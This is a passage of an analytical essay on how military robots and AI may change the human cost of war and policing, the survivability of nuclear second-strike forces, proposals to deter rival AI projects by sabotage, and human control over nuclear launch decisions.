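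The same reasoning applies to police. Police in the United States shoot and kill about a thousand people a year, and officers often say they feared for their lives. A robot could wait to see what a suspect was holding, even if it risked being shot. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present.

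Whether machine forces reduce the human cost of coercion depends on which machines a government buys. A robot whose only means of force is an explosive charge, like the one Dallas police used in 2016, can kill someone but can't arrest them.

### Killing without risk

The legal philosopher Paul Kahn (not the Kahn of the West Point survey) argued in a 2002 essay on "riskless warfare" that an army that faces no danger loses its right to fight as an army. *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry* (Simpson 2015) sets out his argument. In an ordinary war, a soldier may kill enemy soldiers who threaten nobody at that moment, such as men asleep in a barracks. Paul Kahn thinks this permission comes from the danger each side poses to the other. If one side becomes so strong that the other can't endanger it, the permission lapses. The strong side then has to behave like police, who may use force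 only against people they reasonably suspect of wrongdoing, and may kill only to stop an imminent threat to life.

One reply to Paul Kahn's argument is that soldiers also fight to protect other people. A militia shelling a village endangers the villagers even if it can't harm a drone pilot a thousand kilometres away, and the pilot is surely permitted to stop it. Kahn's argument is stronger once the shelling is over and the militiamen have gone home.

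Simpson objects that policing would put the strong side back in danger. Police can't blow up a building just because the people inside are planning a massacre. They have to go in and arrest them, or wait for them to come out. Soldiers who tried this against an armed enemy would come under fire and lose the safety that was supposed to oblige them to act as police. The fighting might also drag on and kill more people than a short battle would. But Simpson thinks technology could remove his objection if it let a strong army make arrests without exposing its soldiers. He has physically enhanced soldiers in mind, but robots that could make arrests would meet this condition more fully.

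If this is right, governments with capable machine forces would have a duty to kill far less than armies do now. The American record with drones suggests they wouldn't readily accept it. *Enduring problem of grey drone violence* (2021) describes how successive administrations used armed drones outside war zones without clearly treating the killings as either war or law enforcement, each of which has agreed rules. In an essay that *Ethics, Technology & War* introduces, the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that low risk tempts governments to use drones more often and to relax the rules. He says the Obama administration did relax them, without public debate.

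A force can also spare its own soldiers by moving the danger onto others. If robots save fifty soldiers but kill fifty more villagers than the soldiers would have, the total is unchanged, but people who never agreed to fight now bear the risk. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) make the fair redistribution of risk their central test. They defend killer robots that pass it, and believe some would. *Robots and Respect* makes a philosophical case for a ban that doesn't depend on the number of deaths, so showing that a robot killed fewer people than soldiers do would not answer it.

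### Wars that start easily and end slowly

The political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expects automation to make wars more frequent and less decisive. He starts from the puzzle of why wars happen, since most end in a settlement that both sides would do better to reach without fighting. They often can't agree beforehand because they disagree about who would win or how much the other side would endure, and each has a reason to bluff. Fighting gradually resolves these disagreements.

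Robots make it easier for a government to start fighting, and they also make it harder for its enemy to judge its resolve. A government that loses a hundred soldiers and carries on has shown that it cares about the outcome. If it loses a hundred robots, its enemy learns little about how it would react to a hundred deaths. The enemy may reasonably suspect that the government joined the war only because it was risking so few lives, and decide to hold out.

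If a country replaces its soldiers with machines, Gartzke expects weaker opponents to attack its leaders, supply lines, allies and eventually civilians, because destroying the machines would put less pressure on its government than killing soldiers. In October 1993 the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid's forces killed 18 Americans in Mogadishu, and President Bill Clinton soon announced a withdrawal, which he would hardly have done over the loss of 18 robots.

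This part of his argument needs some qualification. Most insurgents can't reach the United States, so they would probably direct much of their violence at the local police, officials and interpreters who work with the foreigners. Rebels against their own government would have easier targets, such as the families of its officials.

If both sides fight with robots, the side whose robots lose may still refuse to give in. Weeks of bombing in 1991 didn't persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait, and it took a ground offensive to drive his army out. Gartzke thinks the winner of a battle between robots would have to offer generous terms, destroy the factories that could build a new robot army, or start hurting people. He illustrates the difficulty with a *Star Trek* episode in which two planets fight a war by computer simulation, and each sends its simulated casualties to be killed. The deaths would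 eventually make one side give in, but either planet would gain by cheating.

Gartzke also sees one way automation could protect civilians. Victors have sometimes expelled or terrorised a population partly to stop it from raising another army. They would have less reason to do so if the enemy's strength depended on its factories.

### How many extra operations would cancel the gain

Arkin and Gartzke could both be right, since machines might kill fewer people in each operation and also lead governments to launch more operations. If each operation kills 1,000 people, ten operations kill 10,000. If machines halve the deaths per operation, ten operations kill 5,000 and fifteen kill 7,500, but twenty kill 10,000, as many as ten did without machines.

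If machines multiply the deaths per operation by *r* and the number of operations by *k*, they multiply total deaths by *r* × *k*. There is no net saving of lives once *k* reaches 1/*r*. About 11 percent more operations would cancel a 10 percent cut in deaths per operation, while cancelling a 90 percent cut would take a tenfold increase. Longer wars have the same effect as more wars. If machines halve the deaths per month, but wars become a third more common and last 50 percent longer, total deaths do not change.

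In 2017 Kyle Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit, defended autonomous weapons on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, by calculating how they would affect war deaths. He started from an estimate that civilians make up half of all war deaths. If both sides replaced every soldier with a machine and nothing else changed, deaths per war would halve, so the number of wars would have to double to cancel the benefit. He then modelled how governments weigh the drawbacks of war. In this model, robots would raise total casualties only if governments saw the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of a war's total drawbacks. He acknowledged that casualties could rise or fall, and thought robots would do better in wars of national defence than in foreign interventions.

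His doubt about interventions is well founded, because most of the people killed in them are on the other side. About 4,800 soldiers of the American-led coalition died in the Iraq war that began in 2003, along with well over 100,000 Iraqis. If robots had replaced all the coalition's troops and fought exactly as the troops did, the death toll would have fallen by less than 5 percent. One extra war of that kind for every twenty would have cancelled that reduction. Robots would make a large difference only if they killed far fewer Iraqis, which again depends on restraint and capture.

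Bogosian also replies that anyone who wants to keep soldiers at risk to discourage war should oppose body armour and army medics too. This is a fair challenge to a ban justified only by that argument. But it doesn't show that replacing soldiers with machines would have little effect on the number of wars, because a government that sends soldiers in body armour still has to expect some of them to die. He adds that a government might hesitate to risk an expensive robot force. That could well be true of robot warships, but many of the drones in Ukraine cost a few hundred dollars.

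Nobody knows the value of *r* or *k*. To measure *r*, researchers would have to know how many people human troops would have killed in the same place with the same orders, and they would have to include deaths from retaliation elsewhere. To measure *k*, they would have to know which operations a government would have skipped if it had had to send people. Even an exact count of the extra operations wouldn't show their human cost, because some might save lives. In April 1994, Belgium withdrew its peacekeepers from Rwanda after Rwandan soldiers murdered ten of them. A country with robots to send might have kept a force there during the genocide, which killed at least half a million people over about three months.

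### Whether drones make people readier to use force

Surveys come closest to measuring *k*. For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online labour market and gave each a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Its aim was to fight terrorists, stop mass killing, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, or protect a foreign government from violent overthrow. They randomly assigned about 300 people to each of the twelve combinations of method and aim. The drone stories stated that no American personnel would be at risk.

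Participants in Walsh and Schulzke's study expected the fewest American casualties from using drones and the most from using ground troops. They supported drone attacks more than ground attacks for all four aims, but the difference was modest. The average response in every version lay between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve", and the effect of drones was about as large as the difference in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public towards supporting a war but would rarely make an unpopular war popular.

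People also preferred drones to piloted aircraft for every aim except stopping mass killing, for which they preferred the aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke couldn't explain the exception. It counts against the hope that safer weapons will make publics more willing to prevent another genocide like Rwanda's, though a single experiment with volunteers recruited online can't settle that.

A larger problem with using the survey to estimate *k* is that leaders don't always ask the public, so responses about hypothetical attacks don't account for wars that a president never has to put to a vote. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that its air campaign in Libya, which included drones, didn't count as "hostilities" under the law that limits a president's power to fight without approval. One of its reasons was that American forces faced little danger.

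The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, recorded 57 American strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under President George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama, most of them by drones. That is nearly ten times as many, but *k* should not be set at ten, because the United States had many more drones by Obama's time and the threat it was fighting had changed. Some strikes may also have replaced more harmful operations, like the Pakistani army's attack on the Taliban in the Swat valley in 2009, when about two million people fled their homes. The count shows that a government with drones may use them a great deal, but not what it would have done without them.

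Machines may also make a crisis easier to stop. Bogosian suggests that a country can accept money for a lost robot but not for a dead soldier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Donald Trump prepared a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found that much harder to say if a crew had died. The example counts against a high *k*, although the absence of a crew may also have made Iran more willing to shoot.

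### When nobody resists

All of these estimates count deaths, but the most powerful machine forces might kill nobody. Gartzke expects opponents who see no chance of winning to submit, so a population that faced robots on every street might never resist. The philosopher Jennifer Kling uses the word "slaughter" for one-sided killing of people who can't fight back. If nobody resisted, there would be no slaughter in this sense, and the government's coercion would add nothing to a count of deaths and injuries.

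Two Soviet invasions show some of what a count of deaths leaves out. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, about 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died. In August 1968 several hundred thousand troops from the Soviet Union and its allies entered Czechoslovakia, whose army had orders not to resist. They killed somewhat more than a hundred civilians that year. Judged by deaths alone, the second invasion was much better, and the Czechoslovak leaders had good reason to keep their army in its barracks. But the invasion ended a popular programme of reform, and Czechs and Slovaks lived with the result for two decades.

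The political philosopher Philip Pettit counts people as unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a gentle master, for example, is still unfree. On this view, a population that obeys because resistance is hopeless has lost its freedom even if the machines never fire.

A rough calculation can compare the deaths that machine forces would prevent with the years of dictatorship they would add. In a hypothetical country of ten million people, human police would kill 1,000 protesters before refusing to continue, and the government would then fall. If machines replaced the police, nobody would protest and the government would last another thirty years. If each protester would otherwise have lived 45 more years, the killings would take 45,000 years of life. With machines, people would instead spend 300 million person-years under a government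 they would have removed. That is the worse outcome if each of those years is as bad as losing more than about 80 minutes of life, which seems a low estimate of the harm of living under a dictatorship.

Some people will reject this sum because they don't believe that small losses to many people can together outweigh a thousand deaths. The sum is also right only if the uprising would have succeeded. If the police would have gone on shooting until the crowd gave up, the machines saved a thousand people without depriving the country of any freedom it would otherwise have won.

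Peaceful streets also look the same whether people are content or afraid. Residents of a town with robot police and hardly any crime might be glad of the robots, and they have lost little if they can vote to remove them and that vote would be carried out. Residents of another town with the same robots and the same crime figures might have no such vote, and their government could find out what they thought only by letting them demonstrate without punishment.

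## Whether AI could end nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It lets a government refuse the demands of a country with a far stronger army. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are stronger too, yet the United States has taken care not to fight Russia directly. If AI took this protection away, the country with the best automated forces might be able to dictate terms to every other country.

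### How nuclear weapons survive an attack

A second strike is a nuclear retaliation by weapons that survived an enemy's first attack. A counterforce attack tries to prevent a second strike by hitting the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command instead of its cities. A country's ability to retaliate depends on how many of its weapons would survive, not just how many it has. If it kept a thousand warheads at one air base, a single bomb could destroy them all. A country with only sixteen missiles on one submarine might still be able to retaliate, provided the submarine was at sea when the attack came.

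Governments protect their nuclear missiles by putting them in silos, concrete shafts that only a very close explosion can wreck, or by hiding them in submarines. Russia and China also keep some moving on large trucks. Governments also build enough weapons that an attacker is unlikely to destroy every one. The United States combines silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

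The political scientist Daryl Press (2023) explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that the physical properties of nuclear weapons favour the side hiding them. The weapons are small enough to conceal, a few surviving weapons can do terrible damage, and missiles are hard to shoot down. Experts disagree about how likely retaliation has to be to deter an attack. Optimists think that even a small chance of losing a city will deter almost anyone. Pessimists answer that deterrence also has to work on an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war. According to Press, nearly all nuclear states side with the pessimists when they plan their own forces. China was long the exception, but it began building a more secure arsenal as it grew more powerful.

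*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the attacker's choice into a formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the whole arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the strike itself. Attacking pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If the attacker would lose almost nothing in the strike itself and has a 90 percent chance of success, the gain has to be worth at least a ninth of the damage that retaliation would do. At 50 percent, it has to be worth at least as much as the damage. Many leaders would refuse to risk their capital city even with a 90 percent chance of success, whatever the gain, so the formula probably understates how strongly retaliation deters.

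### Destroying every launcher

Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is about 60 percent for ten launchers (0.95 to the tenth power) and about 0.6 percent for a hundred. By the formula, the prize would have to be worth two-thirds of the damage from retaliation with ten launchers, and about 170 times the damage with a hundred. To have a 60 percent chance of destroying all hundred, the attacker would need about a 99.5 percent chance of destroying each one.

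This result depends heavily on each launcher's survival being independent of the others'. Suppose instead that all hundred launchers hide in the same kind of tunnel, and the only uncertainty is whether the attacker's sensors can see into it. If there is a 95 percent chance that they can, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying every launcher and a 5 percent chance of destroying none. On average five launchers still survive, but the chance of a perfect strike rises from 0.6 percent to 95 percent.

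A much smaller chance of a common failure also matters. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the attacker has found a flaw that exposes every launcher, and the 95 percent figure applies otherwise, the chance of a perfect strike is about 10.5 percent. The flaw might be a radio habit, a component from one supplier or a strait that every submarine has to pass through, and the defender may not know about it. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often didn't know how exposed its submarines were. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a breakthrough can turn a country's safest weapons into its most vulnerable ones without any visible sign.

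An attacker's weapons can also fail together, since one fault in the targeting software could make them all miss. The defender's best remedy is a mixed force, because a method of finding submarines won't reveal missiles on trucks. AI would therefore be more dangerous if it found a weakness that many of the defender's weapons share than if it slightly improved the odds of destroying each one.

### What AI could do against each kind of weapon

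Missile silos were becoming more vulnerable before AI contributed much. An attacker knows where they are, and missiles have become far more accurate. Press calculates that two American warheads had about a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance today. At that rate, an attack on 200 silos would still leave eight standing on average, but better accuracy also lets an attacker aim three or more warheads at each. A government can launch its missiles before the attack lands, but it has only minutes to act on a warning that may be false.

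#### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so hunters depend mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in February 2009. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described how AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes, and pick out patterns that people would miss.

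Such software would have a problem with false alarms. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that hunters have to accept more false alarms to get a higher chance of detection, and that signal processing can't remove this limit. Suppose the hunters divide an ocean into a million squares, ten of which contain a submarine. A detector that never misses a submarine, but wrongly flags one empty square in a thousand, would report about 1,010 submarines. The hunters could check each report with other sensors, but the submarines would move in the meantime, and the enemy can plant decoys that play recordings of a submarine. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one would be a disaster for the attacker.

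Forecasts differ on whether missile submarines will remain hard to find. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (ANU, 2020) reports an Australian National University study that concluded these submarines were likely to lose their advantages. Stefanick expects American, Russian and Chinese submarines to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond. Russia and China keep theirs close to home, where their navies can use the new sensors and drones to protect them. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection, and that the improvement is incremental.

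Sanchez's work is the best reason to doubt that submarines will become easy to find soon, because it tests the proposed methods individually. It can't rule out a detection method nobody has thought of, and navies would be slow to respond to one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly sped up science, an enemy might find a weakness in the submarine long before the navy could replace it.

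#### Missiles on trucks

AI has a better chance of finding mobile launchers on land. Armies already have photographs of these launchers, including some from parades in Beijing, and more satellite images than their analysts can study. In 1991 the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but sensors have since become much better and more varied.

A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour and drops out of sight for ten minutes could be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If better tracking cut the gap to one minute, the area would be about three square kilometres. Roads would narrow both figures, but the hundredfold difference shows why tracking matters to an attacker with a limited number of warheads. Cheap countermeasures work for the same reason, since a launcher that drives twice as fast has four times the area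 to hide in. Lalwani adds that a defender can hang nets over roads, build decoys or, in a crisis, attack the satellites.

In an earlier study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li Bin of Tsinghua University concluded that China's DF-31 missiles might not survive an attack by the huge American arsenal, but that fairly simple countermeasures made it doubtful that a proposed radar system could keep track of them. Since then, AI has probably made mobile missiles easier to track, without making success certain.

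#### Missile defence and command

An attacker with good missile defences doesn't have to destroy every launcher. Suppose each of the hundred launchers carries one warhead, and the defences have an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each surviving missile. The chance that nothing gets through rises from 0.6 percent to about 61 percent. Press worries about combining a first strike with missile defences, because defences that would fail against a full attack might stop the few missiles that survive.

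No country has a defence that good against a major nuclear power. Incoming warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and the defender has less than half an hour to sort them from decoys and hit them. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. An essay on LessWrong, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, estimates that reliably destroying even one modern North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 space-based interceptors, because they would have to cover the whole planet. AI might help tell warheads from decoys, but the software would learn from the rival's test flights, which the rival can make misleading. A state could also deliver a nuclear weapon by torpedo or smuggle one into a port.

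An attacker could try to stop the order to fire from reaching the weapons instead of destroying them. Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems that leaders use to decide on a launch, order it and have it carried out. In the United States it includes more than 150 systems. AI could help hackers find flaws in communications and warning networks, though it can't do much about a bunker 700 metres underground. The danger from hacking is the hardest for outsiders to judge because states keep their networks and their best cyberattacks secret.

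Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that nuclear weapons themselves are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. An attacker couldn't rehearse on the real command network, because a rehearsal, if discovered, might look like the start of a nuclear war. Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. A cyberattack alone seems more likely to give an attacker time to hunt for launchers than to disarm a major power.

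### How much of a lead would be enough?

Keir Lieber and Press gave an early public warning that arsenals were becoming more vulnerable. In the Belfer Center's 2017 policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they argue that greater accuracy has made hardening less effective, better sensors have made concealment less effective, and arms cuts since the Cold War have reduced the protection that comes from numbers. They expect the weaker nuclear states to have the most trouble. Their case is convincing for a small arsenal in silos but much less so for American submarines. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for including those submarines. Press still thinks a country can build a survivable force, as long as it mixes mobile and hardened weapons and doesn't rely on submarines alone.

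Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold. They imagine a president who is told that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon. To order a strike, the president would have to trust that the system had correctly identified every decoy, and risk the country's cities on an attack that nobody could test beforehand. They also note that the United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948 and a strike would not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning much of Europe.

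Some planners would also accept a strike that left some enemy weapons intact. American policy has long included damage limitation, the aim of destroying as many enemy weapons as possible because losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. In peacetime, the prospect of five launchers out of a hundred surviving would be a strong reason not to attack, but a president who was already convinced that the enemy was about to fire all hundred might attack anyway.

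The interviewees are more worried about a sudden leap in AI, which could give one state an advantage before its rivals could adapt. Rivals would see a new missile shield or a huge network of underwater sensors being built, but they might not notice that software had become much better at analysing images from existing satellites. Winter-Levy thinks armies would still need time to test such software and change their plans, but no one knows how much time.

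*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is less reassuring, mainly because Pimpale expects AI to make weapons cheaper. To disarm a rival, an attacker has to get past its plans to launch on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and stop any surviving missiles, all at once. Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has kept this out of reach. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold for the leading country, which could then afford satellites to watch the oceans and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. An attacker also has to overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. More accurate missiles could weaken that taboo by carrying smaller warheads, and he estimates that a disarming attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

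His figures don't quite support the reversal he describes. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the cost of the interceptor that stops it falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold cut. But he forecasts a tenfold cut, which would leave the interceptor costing $1 million, as much as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

Pimpale also uses the accounts of two rocket companies to show how much work AI could take over. Research makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall to 31 to 51 percent of the original, a two- to threefold reduction. Pimpale expects further savings in parts and manufacturing, since a $100,000 satellite component may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Costs may well fall a great deal, but a tenfold reduction would require most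 of these savings together. His plan for finding submarines also relies on satellites, but Sanchez examined them and found that they would not help.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrents mainly give a state time, which helps only if it has enough AI to build better ones. It argues that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has a strong AI industry. Russia has many warheads but little AI, so it might keep its missiles while its economy became irrelevant and its government eventually collapsed, as the Soviet one did. The smaller nuclear states would be easier to disarm or to pressure through trade. North Korea is a good reason to doubt that economic pressure would be enough. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic weight, according to Winter-Levy, and still can't make it concede much that it cares about.

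Fear of a disarming strike could weaken nuclear stability long before anyone could carry one out. In 2018, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported on workshops with nuclear and AI experts. The experts disagreed about what AI would be able to do by 2040. Geist and Lohn concluded that AI's effect on nuclear stability would depend at least as much on what rivals believed about it as on its actual capabilities.

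This conclusion still seems sound. Governments that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack may build more warheads, make their mobile launchers faster and let lower-ranking officers order a launch, all of which raise the risk of an accident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. But the Modern War Institute argues that AI will improve decoys and deception as well as detection, and that a state unsure of the nuclear balance may be less willing to strike first.

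### Deterring a rival by threatening its AI

Some researchers want to stop any state from gaining a decisive lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a name modelled on mutual assured destruction. They argue that if a rival were building AI that might make a great power's missiles useless, that power would sabotage the project by hacking it or, at worst, by bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain much by racing for dominance.

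*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps explain why states may feel an urge to act early. In a nuclear standoff, both sides can survive by waiting because neither can disarm the other. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates completely and the loser has no second strike, so a state gains no safety by waiting. Under MAIM, states therefore threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

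They hope states can make such sabotage less dangerous by agreeing on terms beforehand. States would declare what would provoke them, above all fully automated AI research, with AI systems building their own successors. They would start with minor disruption and escalate only if a rival carried on. They would also allow inspections and avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that suggested they were preparing to rush to superintelligence.

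Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage might not deter. A state that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, but a state that defies MAIM loses only its AI project, which it would also lose by halting, so it may as well carry on and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that carrying on would be expensive, because the state would have to protect the project against sabotage, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. This suggests that the threat could delay a determined state, which is much less than nuclear deterrence has achieved.

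A saboteur would also have to know when to act, as Jason Ross Arnold stresses in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. In 1949, American aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. The Modern War Institute notes that nothing comparable is likely to reveal the first superintelligent AI. David Abecassis adds that automated research might produce one within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier limit.

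Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, question whether any state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage. But if nuclear deterrence would survive even an overwhelming advantage in AI, a state would have much less reason to risk a war over a rival's data centre. The case for MAIM therefore depends partly on the unresolved argument about submarines and launchers.

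Iran is a discouraging precedent for this kind of sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand of its uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. The United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the two countries were at war in 2026. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas anyone who bombed a data centre in the United States or China would be attacking a nuclear power on its own soil. Inspections and clearer warnings seem worth having even without the threat of such attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an AI race would tempt states to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopted their plan.

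### Nuclear weapons against a robot army

If second strikes remain possible, a nuclear state can probably deter a foreign robot army that it couldn't defeat. Suppose a country with ten million military robots threatens to conquer one with few robots but a hundred well-hidden warheads. The warheads would be a poor way to destroy ten million scattered machines, but they could destroy the invader's cities. That threat could deter the invader even if it were willing to lose its robots.

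A nuclear threat is believable only when enough is at stake. Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States wouldn't risk its own cities over the invasion. They conclude that a nuclear state that fell far behind in AI would lose much of its power abroad but could still defend its territory. The leading state might fight more proxy wars, in which outside powers back opposing sides, because it could expect to win them.

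Nuclear weapons don't fully protect even a country's home territory. Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable bombers deep inside Russia. According to Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, Russia had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. It used no nuclear weapons in either case, probably because neither attack threatened the government's survival. A country with a robot army could try to exploit such restraint by taking an empty island one year and a border district the next. Each step might be too small to justify a nuclear war, but the attacker couldn't know in advance which one would start it.

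Deterrence also depends on how much the attacker's rulers mind losing their cities. In the comments below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its writer suggests that a government might take more risks with civilians' lives once it no longer needed their labour. D in the formula would then be lower, so a smaller prize would make an attack worthwhile. The writer expects this to encourage reckless bargaining more than deliberate nuclear war. Rulers would still value their own lives and their machines, and most would care about at least some of their people. But deterrence could weaken even if every submarine stayed hidden.

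### Citizens and their own rulers

Nuclear weapons don't protect people from their own government, because the government holds them. Rulers can't easily use them at home either, since doing so would destroy the place they are trying to govern. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads in August 1991, but they didn't help the coup plotters against the crowd outside the Russian parliament.

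A nuclear arsenal can leave citizens more exposed to their own ruler by keeping foreign armies away. Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003. When his forces attacked rebels in 2011, NATO aircraft bombed them, and he was overthrown and killed within months. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. Foreign intervention often goes badly, and Libya later fell into another civil war, so deterring it doesn't always leave people worse off. Still, a ruler with obedient machine forces and a secure second strike would have little to fear from a mutiny or an invasion.

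### Why more states might want the bomb

A country that can't match its neighbour's automated forces has a strong reason to want nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it anyway. Countries that rely on American protection would have to ask whether the United States would still risk its cities for them against a rival with much better AI. Polls in South Korea have for years found that around 70 percent of people favour the country having its own nuclear weapons.

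A new arsenal would start small, when it is most vulnerable to a first strike. If it had ten launchers, each with a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, there would be only a 40 percent chance that at least one survived. Neighbours might attack when there were even fewer launchers, or before the first weapon was ready, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Better analysis of satellite images could make a weapons programme harder to hide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists preventive war among the nuclear dangers of an AI race.

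Cheap drones, mines and dependable allies might protect a small country with less risk than building nuclear weapons, as long as its opponent's lead in AI was modest. If the lead were too large for those defences to work, the country would want nuclear weapons more but would also be less able to build them safely.

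## Human decisions in launching nuclear weapons

Leaders want their nuclear weapons always to launch on a valid order and never to launch otherwise, but measures that help with one goal often hurt the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. For example, a submarine that survives a first strike is a deterrent only if its crew will fire when ordered, but a crew that will fire on any order, including one based on a mistake, endangers its own country.

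### From the sensor to the crew

The United States has disclosed more about its launch procedure than other nuclear states have. If Russia launched missiles from Siberia, American satellites would detect the heat of their engines within about a minute, and radars would detect the missiles some minutes later. Officers in Colorado would compare the two sources and report how confident they were that the attack was real. People have stopped false alarms at this stage. On 9 November 1979, for example, screens in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and called off the alert within minutes.

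If the officers believed the warning, the president would join a conference call with military and civilian advisers. Missiles from Russia take about half an hour to arrive, so after the officers' checks the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. The advisers could argue against a launch but not veto it, because only the president has the authority to order it. If the president ordered a launch, the Pentagon would send a short coded message to the crews.

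A squadron of American land-based missiles has five underground launch centres, each with two officers who compare the launch order with codes in a safe and turn their keys. According to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, two centres are enough to launch all fifty missiles, so three of the five crews could refuse without preventing the launch. General Xu's superiors had to telephone other officers to get around his refusal, but engineers designed the squadron to launch despite such refusals. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the US Air Force discharged him.

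Launch authority, the right to order a launch, is only a small part of nuclear command and control, which also includes warning and communications. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, stresses this difference and points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a huge number of ordinary military and intelligence networks feed, or could feed, into the nuclear command systems. Governments can easily promise not to give AI launch authority, since hardly any leader wants to give it up, but they have much stronger reasons to use AI in the rest of the system.

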